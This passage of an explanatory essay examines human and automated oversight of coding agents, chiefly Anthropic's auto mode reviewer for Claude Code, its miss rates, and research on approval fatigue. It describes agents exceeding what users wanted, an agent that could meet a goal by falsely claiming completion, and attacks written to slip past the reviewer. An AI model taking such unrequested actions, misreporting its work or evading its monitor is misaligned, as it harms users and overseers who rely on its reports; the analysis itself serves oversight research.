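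They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people presumably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, such a low refusal rate would have to rise a lot before human approval became a dependable safeguard.

### Software that answers the prompts

The product was auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026 as an option for teams, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans in August but kept it optional for enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change.

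In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a second model, which compares them with the user's messages and a list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as deleting stored data in bulk. The second model receives the agent's commands but not its explanations. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the second model into approving something, and found that including them made the second model a worse reviewer.

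A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders those flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first pass alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

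In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user, reading the same prompt, would at least know what they had meant.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 commands from the test with paid testers, and it blocked 937 (89%). Adding human review would have helped little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote attacks designed to get past auto mode's reviewer, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

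Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. In sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But auto mode accounts for little of this result, since an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with the permission checks switched off.

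Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Those prompts are rare, so people may read them more carefully, but the user has probably been doing something else when they arrive.

None of this helps with silent defects, because the reviewer checks whether an action is permitted, not whether the code is correct. It doesn't check edits inside the project at all, so it wouldn't stop a billing function that ignores refunds.

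Claude Code has a separate feature that keeps the agent working until it has met a goal. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the model judging the goal relies on the conversation, because it opens no files and runs no commands. An agent could therefore satisfy "Finish the project" by claiming to have finished, so the handbook recommends a goal such as passing all the tests in a particular folder. That goal is better, but the faulty billing function would still meet it if none of the tests included a refund.

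### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go beyond approval fatigue and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who delegate work get less practice at doing it and thinking critically about it, so they become worse at judging the agent's output. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators who were out of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they give no example of a coding agent that has gone through it. Developers train models partly on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident reports that are easy to skim, and these give the next supervisor even less reason to object.

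Their evidence for a lasting loss of ability comes largely from uses of AI other than supervising an agent, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty," but nobody has followed a group of supervisors for a year and tested them at the start and end.

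Evidence is mixed on whether people supervise better or worse as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, while participants in the silent-defect experiment did much better in their second round, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Someone who approves permission requests all day rarely learns which approvals were mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or review related actions in a batch instead of one at a time. They also suggest that employers require breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether anyone notices, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Other signs of failing attention are review times that fall while approvals stay constant,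 and supervisors who stop asking for information as the stakes rise.

Having supervisors write down a view first fits the silent-defect results well. Most of the people who missed a defect had never tested anything specific, and a tool could prompt them to list what might go wrong before it showed them the code. Canaries, which are deliberately planted errors, seem less promising as a way to keep people alert. If attention does lapse after one correct task, an employer would have to plant errors almost constantly, and supervisors would spend much of their time finding them.

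Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Breaks, shifts and rotation depend on having an employer, and someone supervising an agent at home has no colleague to take over.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as they happen. In response to the view that better explanations will be enough, they say that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust the agent more because of them.

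### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, provides the best evidence that people adapt how they supervise agents. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%, The Decoder reports. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the text reposted by The Greek Courier.

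Anthropic sees the fall in approvals as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs their attention. If that is right, the fall is a sign of skill, and Mitchell and colleagues are too pessimistic. The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

The increase in interruptions may also overstate how much more users object. Users who switch the prompts off can no longer object by refusing one, so some of their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves rather than from greater trust.

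An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. The user may have remembered another requirement, or stopped an agent that was doing fine. Users with 750 sessions may also not be typical of people who start using Claude Code, since those who found it hard to control may have given up on it earlier.

A company could settle whether experienced users catch more agent errors than beginners by planting errors in each group's own kind of work and counting how many they caught. The closest test so far is the silent-defect experiment, in which people who often delegated complex tasks to AI caught no more defects than people who rarely did.
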